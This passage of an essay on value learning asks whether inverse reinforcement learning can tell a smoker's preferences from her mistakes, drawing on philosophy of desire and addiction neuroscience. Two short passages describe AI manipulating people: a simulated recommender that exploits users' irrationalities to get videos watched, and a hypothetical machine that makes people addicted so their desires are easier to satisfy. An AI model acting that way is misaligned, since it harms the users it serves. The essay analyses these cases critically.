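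These results also bear on whether a learner would infer hedonism because it is simple. The hypothesis that she wants pleasure requires a score for how pleasant each thing is and an explanation of why she keeps seeing the doctor. A learner guided by simplicity alone could avoid both by concluding that she values whatever she does. Rawat and Rust describe the matching case in economics, where a researcher can fit any behavior perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For the woman with the phone, the difference in reward is then ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, which is again 1.39.

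### Why complete knowledge of behavior is not enough

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything that person would do after any sequence of experiences. Christiano considers the problem wide open, even though it leaves out the difficulty of gathering data.

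Although a more accurate model is a better one in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of the smoker would only let a machine do what she does, including smoking. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair." It determines which parts of her behavior the machine should keep and which it should discard.

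Christiano doubts that it would help much to ask what the human brain is optimizing. The most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue on their behalf.

A brain scan of the smoker would need interpretation before it could separate error from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player who calls a bet against an opponent named Bob. She may want to win money and be judging his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging it by his confident manner. She calls in both cases, though the motives are opposite. If she were a computer program, a programmer could find out which calculation she used by reading the code, but only after working out what each variable stood for.

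### A theorem about people who discount hyperbolically

A learner can have an exact model of a person's planner and still fail to recover her values. Skalse and Abate (2025) use a gym example to illustrate the kind of person they study in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. She can buy a membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third.

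- Before buying: −1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1, so joining and exercising beats going home, which is worth 0.
- At the gym: −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1, so going home beats exercising.

If she is naive, she buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" type, who exercises as she originally planned.

Suppose a second woman likes owning a membership (1 point), mildly enjoys exercise (2 points) and suffers badly from sore muscles afterwards (−6 points). At the gym, exercising is worth 2 − 6 ÷ 2 = −1 to her, the same as for the first woman. Before buying, her best plan is to join and never exercise, which is worth 1. If both women are naive and choose with Boltzmann randomness at β = 1, each buys a membership about 73 percent of the time and, once at the gym, exercises about 27 percent of the time.

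A learner could watch the two women make these choices forever and never tell them apart, even if it knew exactly how they discount. But without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 points to the first woman and −3 to the second. An assistant that mistook one for the other would push the wrong woman to exercise.

Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. For any true reward function, in nearly any environment where every sequence of choices eventually ends, some other reward function produces identical behavior but has a different best course of action for someone who discounts exponentially. The only exception is when the exponential rate matches the person's own discounting over the first step.

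The theorem covers one environment at a time, so evidence from other environments may still help. A learner could distinguish the two women by observing which of them would pay for a cure for sore muscles. The theorem also proves only that a misleading reward function exists, and a learner that initially assigns a low probability to people enjoying unused gym memberships may never infer that function. The proofs assume that the learner is given the discount function, which makes its task easier than it would be in practice. They also don't establish whether the exponential discounter's choice is the right one for her, so someone has to decide that separately.

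### Judgments that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People judge what others want and where others go wrong all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share premises they did not get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions. Some are so obvious that nobody states them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

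A programmer could not write out all such assumptions by hand. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful alternative, in which people label a few clear examples of biases and preferences and the learner generalizes from them. Once it has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without that rough idea, it would treat those texts as more human behavior to predict. It could predict every word of a paper on addiction without taking the paper as evidence about what people prefer, much as a listener can follow a dishonest politician's speech without believing it.

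Armstrong's pessimistic alternative is that biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labeled examples to separate. A learner might then get those examples right and everything else wrong. Addiction is probably one of the harder cases, because enjoying cigarettes and craving them lead to the same purchases.

Language models have since learned from most of that library. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found that models such as GPT-4o draw inferences from people's choices that closely match those other people draw. This is good evidence that a machine can acquire human normative assumptions without a programmer listing them. But both the models and the people read choices as more rational than they are. A learner with this habit would tend to conclude that the smoker smokes because she prefers to.

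People can agree on an assumption and still be wrong. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people learn from their society. If that is right, a learner might classify smoking as an ordinary pleasure if it was trained where most adults smoke, and as a disease if it was trained where few do.

### Inferring values from other values

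A learner can also infer some of a person's values from others it already knows. De Font-Reaulx has never seen Emmanuel Macron's cousin react to a scorpion, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values. A learner could reason the same way about cigarettes without using the smoker's purchases.

Suppose that the smoker values a healthy old age at 100 points, and believes that if she keeps smoking, her chance of having one falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the impact of smoking through her health is

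100 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.8 = −20

If smoking affects nothing else she cares about, its total value to her is r − 20, where r is what smoking is worth to her in itself. The learner now knows either that r is more than 20 or that her smoking is a mistake. This narrows the question to the size of r, which the learner could compare with the value of other pleasures she has paid for or given up.

De Font-Reaulx's method doesn't settle whether a smoker is mistaken. It assumes that people's values fit together through reasonable calculations of cause and effect, which is an assumption about the planner. It also needs some values to start from, and a learner that got those from the degenerate greedy pair would only derive more nonsense. De Font-Reaulx developed the method for a different problem, predicting what people value in situations they have never faced, and leaves open what a machine should do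 for someone who smokes only because she falsely believes it is almost harmless.

### Learners that start with a planner

An engineer might reply that no one builds a learner that considers every possible planner. Real systems start with a narrow family of planners, which excludes the anti-greedy pair and most other absurd ones, and some of these systems work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred the route preferences of drivers and other travelers from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers usually want to reach their destinations and are rarely tempted to take a worse route, and Christiano grants that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains like driving.

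How much a value learner can infer depends on its designer's assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what is good for her. If the value learner assumes only that she will have few regrets in the long run, it can work out her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she follows the Boltzmann formula, it can estimate her whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. But to follow the formula perfectly, she would have to know the exact value of every option, which no real person does.

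Even the weaker assumption implies that someone who has smoked for ten years prefers smoking, since she has had plenty of time to learn otherwise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* offers some reassurance, because fitting β to real data improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases. But the improved rewards can still be wrong, and changing a positive β can't reverse the order of two options. The engineer's reply therefore rules out the absurd explanations of smoking, but the choice between the two familiar ones still depends on which planners the engineer allows.

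### Learning people's weaknesses without their values

An error model is useful to anyone who wants to exploit the errors. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chose one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and scored a point whenever the user watched to the end. Each video had five features related to the user's preferences, such as genre and characters, and five related to the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finished it was

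exp(−D² − T²)

where D is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and T is the distance between the video's tricks and the tricks that work on that user. Only a good match with preferences benefited the user, who received 10 − 100 × D² points, with 0 standing for the value of doing something else.

A recommender that had information about both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish 77 percent of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video the user would most prefer got them to finish only 46 percent, but gave them about 3 points. Recommenders that started with information about only the irrationalities did users the most harm and improved as they learned the preferences, while those that started with only the preferences did the least harm and got worse as they learned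 the irrationalities.

The sizes of these effects depend on the steep penalty that Gorman and Armstrong chose for a poor match, and the harm arises because the recommender's goal is to get videos watched. But effects in the same direction are plausible wherever a company profits from use. A list of the moments when the smoker is weakest would help an assistant keep cigarettes away from her, but it would also help a tobacco company time its advertisements. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn people's values directly instead of deducing them from biases learned first. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, however, that learning values from behavior requires some assumption about the biases.

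An assistant that tries to serve the smoker could still go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can change what people want and assigns a small probability to the idea that whatever they end up wanting is what they truly value. It may expect to score higher by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy than by satisfying the ones they have. For example, it could get someone addicted to something that is easy to supply.

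### Whether an assumption about addiction can avoid begging the question

Some normative assumptions merely restate the conclusion they are meant to support. A programmer who assumes that whatever people do repeatedly is worth it to them will conclude that a smoker prefers to smoke, while one who assumes that everything done under temptation is a mistake will conclude that the smoker doesn't. Neither assumption gives someone who doubts the conclusion a reason to accept it.

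A fairer assumption would not mention addiction, would rest on undisputed cases, and would let the facts determine whether smoking counts as evidence of a preference. One candidate is that a choice based on a false belief is poor evidence of what someone values. People accept this because of cases like the visitor to London who looks the wrong way before crossing, or de Font-Reaulx's shopper who picks up a can of anchovies thinking it is tuna. A learner that assumed this would discount smoking by someone who thinks cigarettes are harmless, but not by someone who knows the risks. It would also discount much heroin use if Bernheim and Rangel are right that the drug distorts the brain's forecasts, but not if they are wrong. A person can therefore accept the assumption without first deciding whether addicts want their drugs.

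False beliefs don't explain enough cases, however. Most American smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit, and few of them can have thought that cigarettes were harmless. To count their smoking as an error, a learner needs a further premise, and the most obvious one is that a person's considered view of her desires counts for more than the desires themselves. This premise too could classify smoking as either an error or a preference, since some smokers, asked when calm, would say that they enjoy smoking and mean to continue. But the premise is a judgment about what matters. Someone who thinks that the desire for a cigarette at midnight matters as much as the resolution to quit in January can reject it without being wrong about any fact of the smoker's behavior.

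## The view that the true preference is the one a person endorses on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of the idea that a person's view of her desires can count for more than the desires themselves. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he argued that many animals have desires, but only people seem to want to have different ones.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and may make sure in advance that he can't. Someone trying to quit smoking usually wants not only to have a desire to abstain but also for that desire to determine what she does. Frankfurt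 called this kind of desire a second-order volition.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt described three addicts who have the same physical addiction and can't resist the drug. The unwilling addict also wants to refrain, and wants that desire to win. He tries everything he can think of and fails every time. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt called the third a wanton, meaning someone with no second-order volitions. The wanton may plan carefully how to get the drug, and may even feel some desire to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire wins.

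A record of doses would look the same for all three addicts, so a learner that fitted a reward function to it would give the drug the same high value each time. A fuller record would include the unwilling addict's struggles, but these would not identify the unwilling addict for certain, because a wanton with conflicting desires might also hesitate or throw the drug away. Economists dispute how much people's attempts to restrain themselves reveal about their preferences.

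The woman who scrolls on 80 nights out of 100 could resemble any of the three. She may go to bed annoyed that she wanted the phone, she may think scrolling is a fine way to end the day, or she may never have thought about it. The learner estimates 1.39 points in favor of scrolling in every case. If reflective endorsement is the standard, that estimate is right for the contented woman and probably too high for the annoyed one. For the woman who has never thought about it, the learner must either rely on her behavior or guess what she would say if she did.

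Frankfurt was explaining what it means for a person's will to be free, and did not claim that second-order volitions show what is good for people. He noted that a person may form them without serious thought. Anyone who treats them as true preferences therefore has to add a condition, such as that the person was calm and well informed when she formed them.

### Preferences about preferences

In 1974, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey put Frankfurt's idea in terms of rankings. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer being someone who would rather abstain. These preferences are consistent because the first ranks actions and the second ranks preferences.

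Suppose an evening is worth 3 points to a smoker if she craves a cigarette and smokes it, 0 if she craves one and goes without, and 5 if she has no craving and doesn't smoke. While the craving lasts, she prefers smoking (3) to going without (0), but she would rather lose the craving (5). An assistant that hid her cigarettes would take her from 3 points to 0, while one that helped her lose the craving would take her to 5. Becker and Murphy's theory supports similar advice, and they regard her as perfectly rational. So a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes doesn't by itself show that she is making a mistake when she smokes.

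The philosopher David Lewis made the stronger claim in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. He described an addict who desires his euphoric daze but hates himself for desiring it and wants to be rid of the desire. On Lewis's theory, this addict doesn't value the daze at all, however strongly he wants it. Lewis added that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, chiefly when they imagine it as fully as possible. A woman who wishes she preferred novels, but has never vividly imagined an evening spent reading one, does not meet this condition.

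Economists have begun to model such preferences formally. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, Ji (2026) models an evaluator who cares about the outcome of a person's choice and also about the choice revealing that the person preferred it to every available alternative. Ji opens with a wife who is upset about undone dishes and wants her husband to *want* to do them. Such an evaluator would rate an evening of reading higher if the reader's phone was within reach than if its battery had died. But describing the evaluator's ranking precisely doesn't establish that a learner should follow it.

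### Why a higher-order desire should have more authority

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked what gives a second-order volition its special standing. It is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The woman wants to scroll, wants to read, and wants her desire to read to win. A value learner that records all three desires still has to decide how much weight to give the third relative to the first, and labeling the third "second-order" doesn't determine that weight.

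Appealing to a third-order desire doesn't help, because someone can ask the same question about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing it forever. He answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work doesn't also need an opinion on whether he wants to want that.

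Watson found this arbitrary, because if decisive commitment is what matters, a person could just as well commit to a course of action, and the higher-order desire would be unnecessary. Watson seems right about how people usually decide. A woman choosing how to spend her evening is more likely to ask what would be best to do than to ask which of her desires she would like to act on.

Watson therefore based his own account on the difference between valuing something and desiring it. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. People can desire things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing any good in injuring him. People can also value a thing less than they want it, as many dieters presumably do with donuts.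 A learner should give the squash player's desire no weight and the dieter's desire some weight, but behavior shows only how strongly each desire moves a person.

This account gives a better answer to the question about authority. A judgment that reading would be the better way to spend the evening is already a judgment about what to do, so it needs no further desire to support it. Watson also points out that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left, whereas she can reject a craving for cigarettes without losing that standpoint. Still, Watson's argument doesn't rule out that a machine should consider her cravings as well as her values.

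Values in Watson's sense are hard for a machine to observe, and he concedes that the distinction is difficult to draw in terms of behavior. But he also holds that something that never inclines a person to act isn't really one of her values. The 20 nights of reading therefore give some support to the woman's claim that she values books. If she had never felt inclined to open one, a learner would have good reason to doubt her.

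### Shame, convention and the time of day

When people appear to be judging their desires, they are sometimes expressing their upbringing. Watson gives the example of a person who was taught that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it after she no longer sees any reason to stay married. She may say that divorce is wicked and feel guilty for considering it. Watson thinks this aversion, like hunger, is not her own judgment. Someone with a puritan upbringing might feel guilty about sexual pleasure while judging it worth pursuing. A learner that took guilt as a sign of reflective disapproval would be wrong about what both people endorse.

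The same doubt applies to surveys about screen time. In the YouGov survey, respondents were much more likely to regret time on social media than time on books and podcasts. Some of that gap may come from the prestige of reading. Someone who regrets scrolling because it left them miserable gives the same answer as someone who regrets it because they think intelligent people read novels.

*Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who compares self-criticism to repairing a boat at sea. The sailors have to stand on some planks while they replace others, and they may choose to stand on a rotten one. Stanovich points out that Frankfurt's account allows a person's higher-order judgments to rest on ideas that harm her. More reflection may help, since she can examine each idea in turn. But two people who start with different ideas might both reflect carefully and end up endorsing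 different preferences.

What a person endorses can also depend on when she reflects. Watson notes that some desires influence a person's judgment while they last, so that she thinks their objects worthwhile only when she has the desire. The woman may sincerely believe at eleven at night that scrolling is a good use of her time, and find this absurd at breakfast. Hunger is different, because people who have just eaten still think it is worthwhile to eat when hungry. A learner could therefore ask about a desire at several times and check whether the person still approves of acting on it when the desire is gone.

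But calm people can also misjudge an appetite they don't feel. Watson remarks that finishing a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed makes no sense to someone who has never craved tobacco. Lewis's condition that a person imagine the thing as fully as possible might favor asking a smoker when she can feel the appeal of a cigarette, while Watson's cool moment favors asking her when she can't. A learner may have to ask at both times and then find a way to choose between the answers.

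Planning ahead doesn't remove the problem. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) cites an experiment in which workers chose between a chocolate bar and an apple to receive at noon a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked them in the early or late afternoon.

### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Many behavioral economists, including Bernheim and Rangel, hope to remove the effects of mistakes from people's preferences and use the corrected preferences to judge what is good for them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell. Correcting preferences would then mean recovering the inner agent's preferences by removing the distortions that the shell adds.

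As Beck reconstructs the argument of Infante and colleagues, no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent, so there is nothing for economists to recover. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists may just be adjusting messy data to fit their model. They compare this to a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker a single location, so that economists have to decide more or less arbitrarily where to place a person with two homes or none. A value learner may be doing the same when it fits one reward function to a person whose desires change during the day.

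The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied with the example of a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but has them anyway and immediately regrets them. Hausman thinks it is uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, and that we can see this without supposing that a rational agent lives inside her. Infante and colleagues responded in *'On the Econ within'*, arguing, according to Beck, that the example makes sense only if there is such an inner agent.

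Beck tries to break this deadlock by distinguishing two meanings of "rational". The word can describe how someone reached her attitudes or whether those attitudes fit together. In the second sense, a person's corrected preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent, and no part of her mind needs to have produced them. Similarly, an auditor can work out what a company's accounts would look like without errors, even if nobody at the company has ever kept them correctly.

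This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but there is often more than one way to make attitudes consistent. The woman who binges on sugar could give up cake, or she could stop regretting it and care a little less about her health. Hausman's example seems easy because her concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret all favor giving up cake. The woman with the phone may like novels, like scrolling and feel only mildly guilty. Consistency alone might then leave a learner with two acceptable sets of preferences, one favoring the book and the other the phone.

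### How a learner could use the standard

Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes a learner that models meta-preferences, which are a person's preferences about her own preferences. The learner starts from the preferences her behavior reveals and adds a term for bias. Something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. For example, she might disown an influence on her choices, such as prejudice or worry, or want her choices to have a property they lack, such as staying the same from morning to evening.

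The learner subtracts the temptation from the estimate of 1.39 points if the woman with the phone disowns it, and subtracts nothing if she is content to be tempted. Her meta-preference therefore settles whether temptation counts as part of what she values, which the learner could not tell from her evenings alone. But the learner has to estimate the strength of the temptation some other way, and if it is weak, scrolling will still have the higher estimated value even though she disowns the temptation.

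Meta-preferences can also conflict with choices that seem sensible. Many people would agree that removing an option they weren't going to take shouldn't change what they choose. Yet a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and would take a different slice if someone had already eaten the largest. On reflection, she may decide that politeness is a fair exception to the rule. Armstrong represents this as a higher preference that overrules the one below it. His learner allows only one more level above that, partly because an endless series might never converge. This may work well enough in practice, but Watson called this kind of cutoff arbitrary.

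Armstrong was also concerned about addicts who want to remain addicts, although they would have preferred never to become addicted. If a learner asks them today, they may answer as Frankfurt's willing addict would, but ten years earlier they would have said the opposite. Armstrong suggests learning from data that the learner can't influence, such as the person's behavior over the past year. But the learner would still have to work out which meta-preferences the person would have endorsed if asked, and its choice of questions could influence the result. For example, the same person might say yes to both "Do you wish you had more self-control?" and "Do you wish you felt less guilty about relaxing?"

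Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should follow people's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, it would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and act where those wishes coincided. This method would give an answer even for the wanton, who has never reflected, and would correct a smoker's belief that cigarettes are harmless. But nobody could check the answer by asking the person as she is now. The extrapolation would also depend on who she currently wishes to be, which shame may have shaped.

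Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that better-corrected preferences are the right goal. A preference ranking doesn't record the reasons behind it, so putting a career ahead of relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Researchers can try to correct for this with meta-preferences or by imagining a fully informed person, but Edelman and colleagues argue that this requires standards the ranking can't provide, such as what counts as full information.

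They propose "thick models of value", which explicitly limit what can count as a value. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about difficult choices and records what they pay attention to when choosing, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to something else. Participants considered, for example, how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The interviews could bring out concerns that a record of which advice each participant favored would miss, such as whether the reply was kind or supportive, and people on both sides might share those concerns. An interview with the woman who scrolls might find that she mainly cares about news from her sister, and an assistant could then help her get it without spending the evening watching strangers' videos.

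Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical and that few people have put it into practice. They also assume part of the answer about addiction, because they list addictions and tastes among the signals that a good model should separate from values. That separation might not fit Frankfurt's willing addict, who would not have things any other way.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that there is no fixed preference to find, because people form their preferences partly by interacting with the machine. Their view departs from much of the field. Smart and colleagues classified 53 percent of the alignment papers they read as treating values as static, although their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time.

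Kanwal and Tran use reflective endorsement as a limit on what a system may do to a person over time:

D(τ, θ_T) < ε

Here τ is everything that happens between the person and the system up to time T, θ_T is her preferences at T, and D measures how strongly she would then wish τ had gone differently. The system must keep D below a tolerance ε. The result can depend on the choice of T. If a system encourages a woman to scroll every night, she may regret it after a year, but after ten years she may have come to scroll willingly and without regret, and the system would pass.

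Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far a system may shift a person's preferences from some baseline, such as how they would have developed without the system. They admit that this baseline works poorly for addiction. A smoker left alone might keep wanting cigarettes, so a system that helped her stop wanting them could exceed the limit. They conclude that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements.

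### Endorsing pleasure

A learner that adopts the reflective standard could still infer hedonism. Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his desire for the drug. Watson, who separates values from desires, thinks that activities driven by appetite may be the most worthwhile part of a person's life. He mentions a report that H. G. Wells considered sex and the attainment of a world society the most important themes of his life. Watson also suggests that people would feel a loss if tasteless capsules fed them and removed their hunger. If so, they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it.

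Most people who endorse pleasure presumably endorse it as one good thing among several, which is not hedonism. But some people, like Bentham, think pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If someone still held this view after calm and informed thought, and wanted to live by it, a learner using this standard would have to conclude that she ultimately values only pleasure, even if most other people would disagree with her view.

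The survey by Benjamin and colleagues suggests that most people would not endorse pursuing happiness alone, since other considerations influenced even those whose answers matched what they would have wanted themselves to choose. But a quick answer to a hypothetical question is very different from careful reflection.

Reflection can also raise the value a learner assigns to pleasure. A woman who works every weekend out of guilt may decide after calm reflection that she wants to enjoy herself more. A learner that assumed reflective people always prefer reading a novel to using their phone would impose its designer's tastes on her. She might also endorse pleasure but reject a particular craving if acting on it no longer gave her much pleasure.

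## Whether compulsive behavior aims at pleasure at all

People can keep craving something after they no longer enjoy it much. The best argument that a value learner would infer hedonism assumes that how strongly people crave cigarettes, slot machines and phones matches how pleasant they find them. If craving can grow without pleasure growing too, a long record of drug use is weak evidence that people want pleasure.

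### Wanting that outgrows liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) defend a theory of addiction they first published in 1993. They hold that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, draws people to rewards and to the cues that predict them. They call this pull incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks, because it can move a person who has no conscious desire. In their view, dopamine doesn't produce liking, which is the pleasure of receiving the reward.

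Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues, so wanting grows with use while liking stays flat or falls. This change in the dopamine system, called sensitization, can last for years after the last dose. Someone who quit long ago and feels no withdrawal may therefore still relapse after walking past a bar.

Suppose that at 25, a man's pull toward a drink and his enjoyment of it are both 3 points. At 35, the pull is 7, but the enjoyment is still 3. A learner that treats his choices as a measure of value will estimate the drink's value to him at 7. If the theory is right and he values the drink only for the enjoyment, its value to him is 3, and the other 4 points reflect nothing he values.

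Berridge and Aldridge describe incentive salience as a form of decision utility, the weight an option carries when someone chooses. Experienced utility is how good the outcome is when it arrives. An IRL system estimates decision utility, so it can't tell the man at 35 from someone who gets more than twice as much enjoyment from drinking. The error differs from the one in Bernheim and Rangel's cue-triggered model, because a person could crave a drink that she correctly expects not to enjoy.

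### Rats without dopamine

To test the theory, researchers needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on wanting. They used rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human infants do. Experimenters put the liquid directly into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach it or choose to drink.

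*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) describes rats that stopped eating after a toxin damaged their dopamine systems, though their facial reactions to tastes were essentially unchanged. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson removed up to 99 percent of the dopamine from the relevant brain areas of rats. Rats in this condition can walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve beside a pile of food unless someone feeds them. They still reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine, and they could learn to dislike a sweet taste. A sedative that doesn't act through dopamine made them like sweetness more.

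Raising dopamine had the opposite effect on wanting. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) studied mice with 10 percent of the normal amount of a protein that clears away dopamine, which left 70 percent more dopamine between their brain cells. The mice were keener to reach a sweet reward at the end of a runway, but their faces showed no extra liking when they tasted sugar. The facial measure could have shown more liking, since Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge report that anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical that the brain makes, more than doubled rats' liking reactions to sugar.

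Some researchers doubt that pleasure is so independent of dopamine. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor shortens rats' bursts of licking, much as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the sugar tastes less good to them. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* answers that a rat licks a spout only if it wants to, so licking reflects both wanting and liking. This reply is fair, but it assumes that facial reactions are a better measure of pleasure. Human evidence helps because people can report what they feel. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

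Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does if it doesn't produce pleasure. *Putting desire on a budget* argues that it changes how much effort an animal will spend. When food takes little or no effort to get, changing dopamine doesn't alter which food the animal prefers. On this view, a learner that saw an animal work harder should infer that effort deterred it less, not that it valued the food more. On either view, the extra work isn't evidence of extra pleasure.

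### Self-stimulation and electric shocks

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let them press a lever to receive a brief current. Some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, and many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure center. A value learner that observed these rats would probably conclude the same.

The experiment showed that rats will work very hard for stimulation of certain brain regions, but it did not separately measure whether they enjoyed it. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a region where rats will also press levers for stimulation, using a current that made the rats eat more. The stimulation did not increase the rats' facial signs of liking sugar, and if anything it increased their signs of disgust.

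A later experiment separated the two more dramatically. Researchers used light to stimulate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but the stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. Robinson and Berridge call this "wanting what hurts" and report that the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant.

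A learner that assumed near-rational choice would infer that these rats value shocks. If it also assumed that animals pursue only pleasure, it would infer that shocks feel good. Some of Olds and Milner's rats may still have felt pleasure, since stimulating other parts of the brain may produce it, but even a high count of lever presses can't show that they did.

### People who worked for drugs they could not feel

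Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had histories of injecting heroin. Each weekday, the volunteers could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light came on briefly after every 100 presses. The dose stayed the same for a week.

The volunteers did not keep working for a placebo. Four of the five kept working for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although their reports of its effects, including how much they liked it, did not differ from those for the placebo. All five worked for 7.5, 15 and 30 milligrams, but they reported liking the drug only at the highest dose.

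Cocaine users behaved similarly in an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe. On one day, one button delivered a very low dose of cocaine and the other delivered salt water. The users insisted that both were placebos and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In *Intranasal cocaine functions as reinforcer on a progressive ratio schedule in humans*, people who could choose between a drug and 25 cents worked harder for cocaine than for a placebo, though they did not rate the effects significantly differently.

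A learner with these ratings could not explain the work by pleasure alone. Liking for the low dose and the placebo was about the same, so no weight on pleasure would account for the work. The learner would have to add something else to its model, such as incentive salience.

The studies were small, and a rating scale may miss a faint pleasure or a slight easing of discomfort. People may also be only modestly motivated to get a weak dose. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster found in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* that when the alternative payment was raised to $2, people worked less for the lowest dose of morphine they had been willing to work for, but not for the highest dose.

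These results are awkward for psychological hedonism whether or not the pull counts as a desire. If it does, people sometimes want things that bring them no noticeable pleasure. If it doesn't, work done under its influence is not evidence of what people want, so a hedonist can't cite addicts' persistence as support. The experiments don't determine whether the pull is a desire, because that depends on a normative assumption about whether an unconscious pull can be part of what a person values.

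### Whether drugs stop being pleasant

There is little evidence that addicts usually get less and less pleasure from their drug, though many people assume they do. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the confusion, because a chart in their 1993 paper showed liking declining moderately. They say their theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking.

The Chicago Social Drinking Project gave young adults alcohol and a placebo in the laboratory, and repeated the test five and ten years later. From the beginning, the 39 people who had alcohol use disorder in the tenth year wanted more alcohol and liked its effects more than the others did. Their wanting grew over the decade. Their liking also rose a little, but the increase was not statistically significant.

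Robinson and Berridge count these results as support for their theory. Andrea King, who led the project, emphasized pleasure instead. University of Chicago Magazine quotes her as saying that the pattern "fits a picture of persistent pleasure seeking". The two readings are compatible, since a steady pleasure can explain why people keep drinking even if it can't explain why they want alcohol more than they used to. With only 39 people in the group, the study couldn't rule out some growth in liking. It also measured wanting by asking people whether they would like more, which may miss wanting they weren't conscious of.

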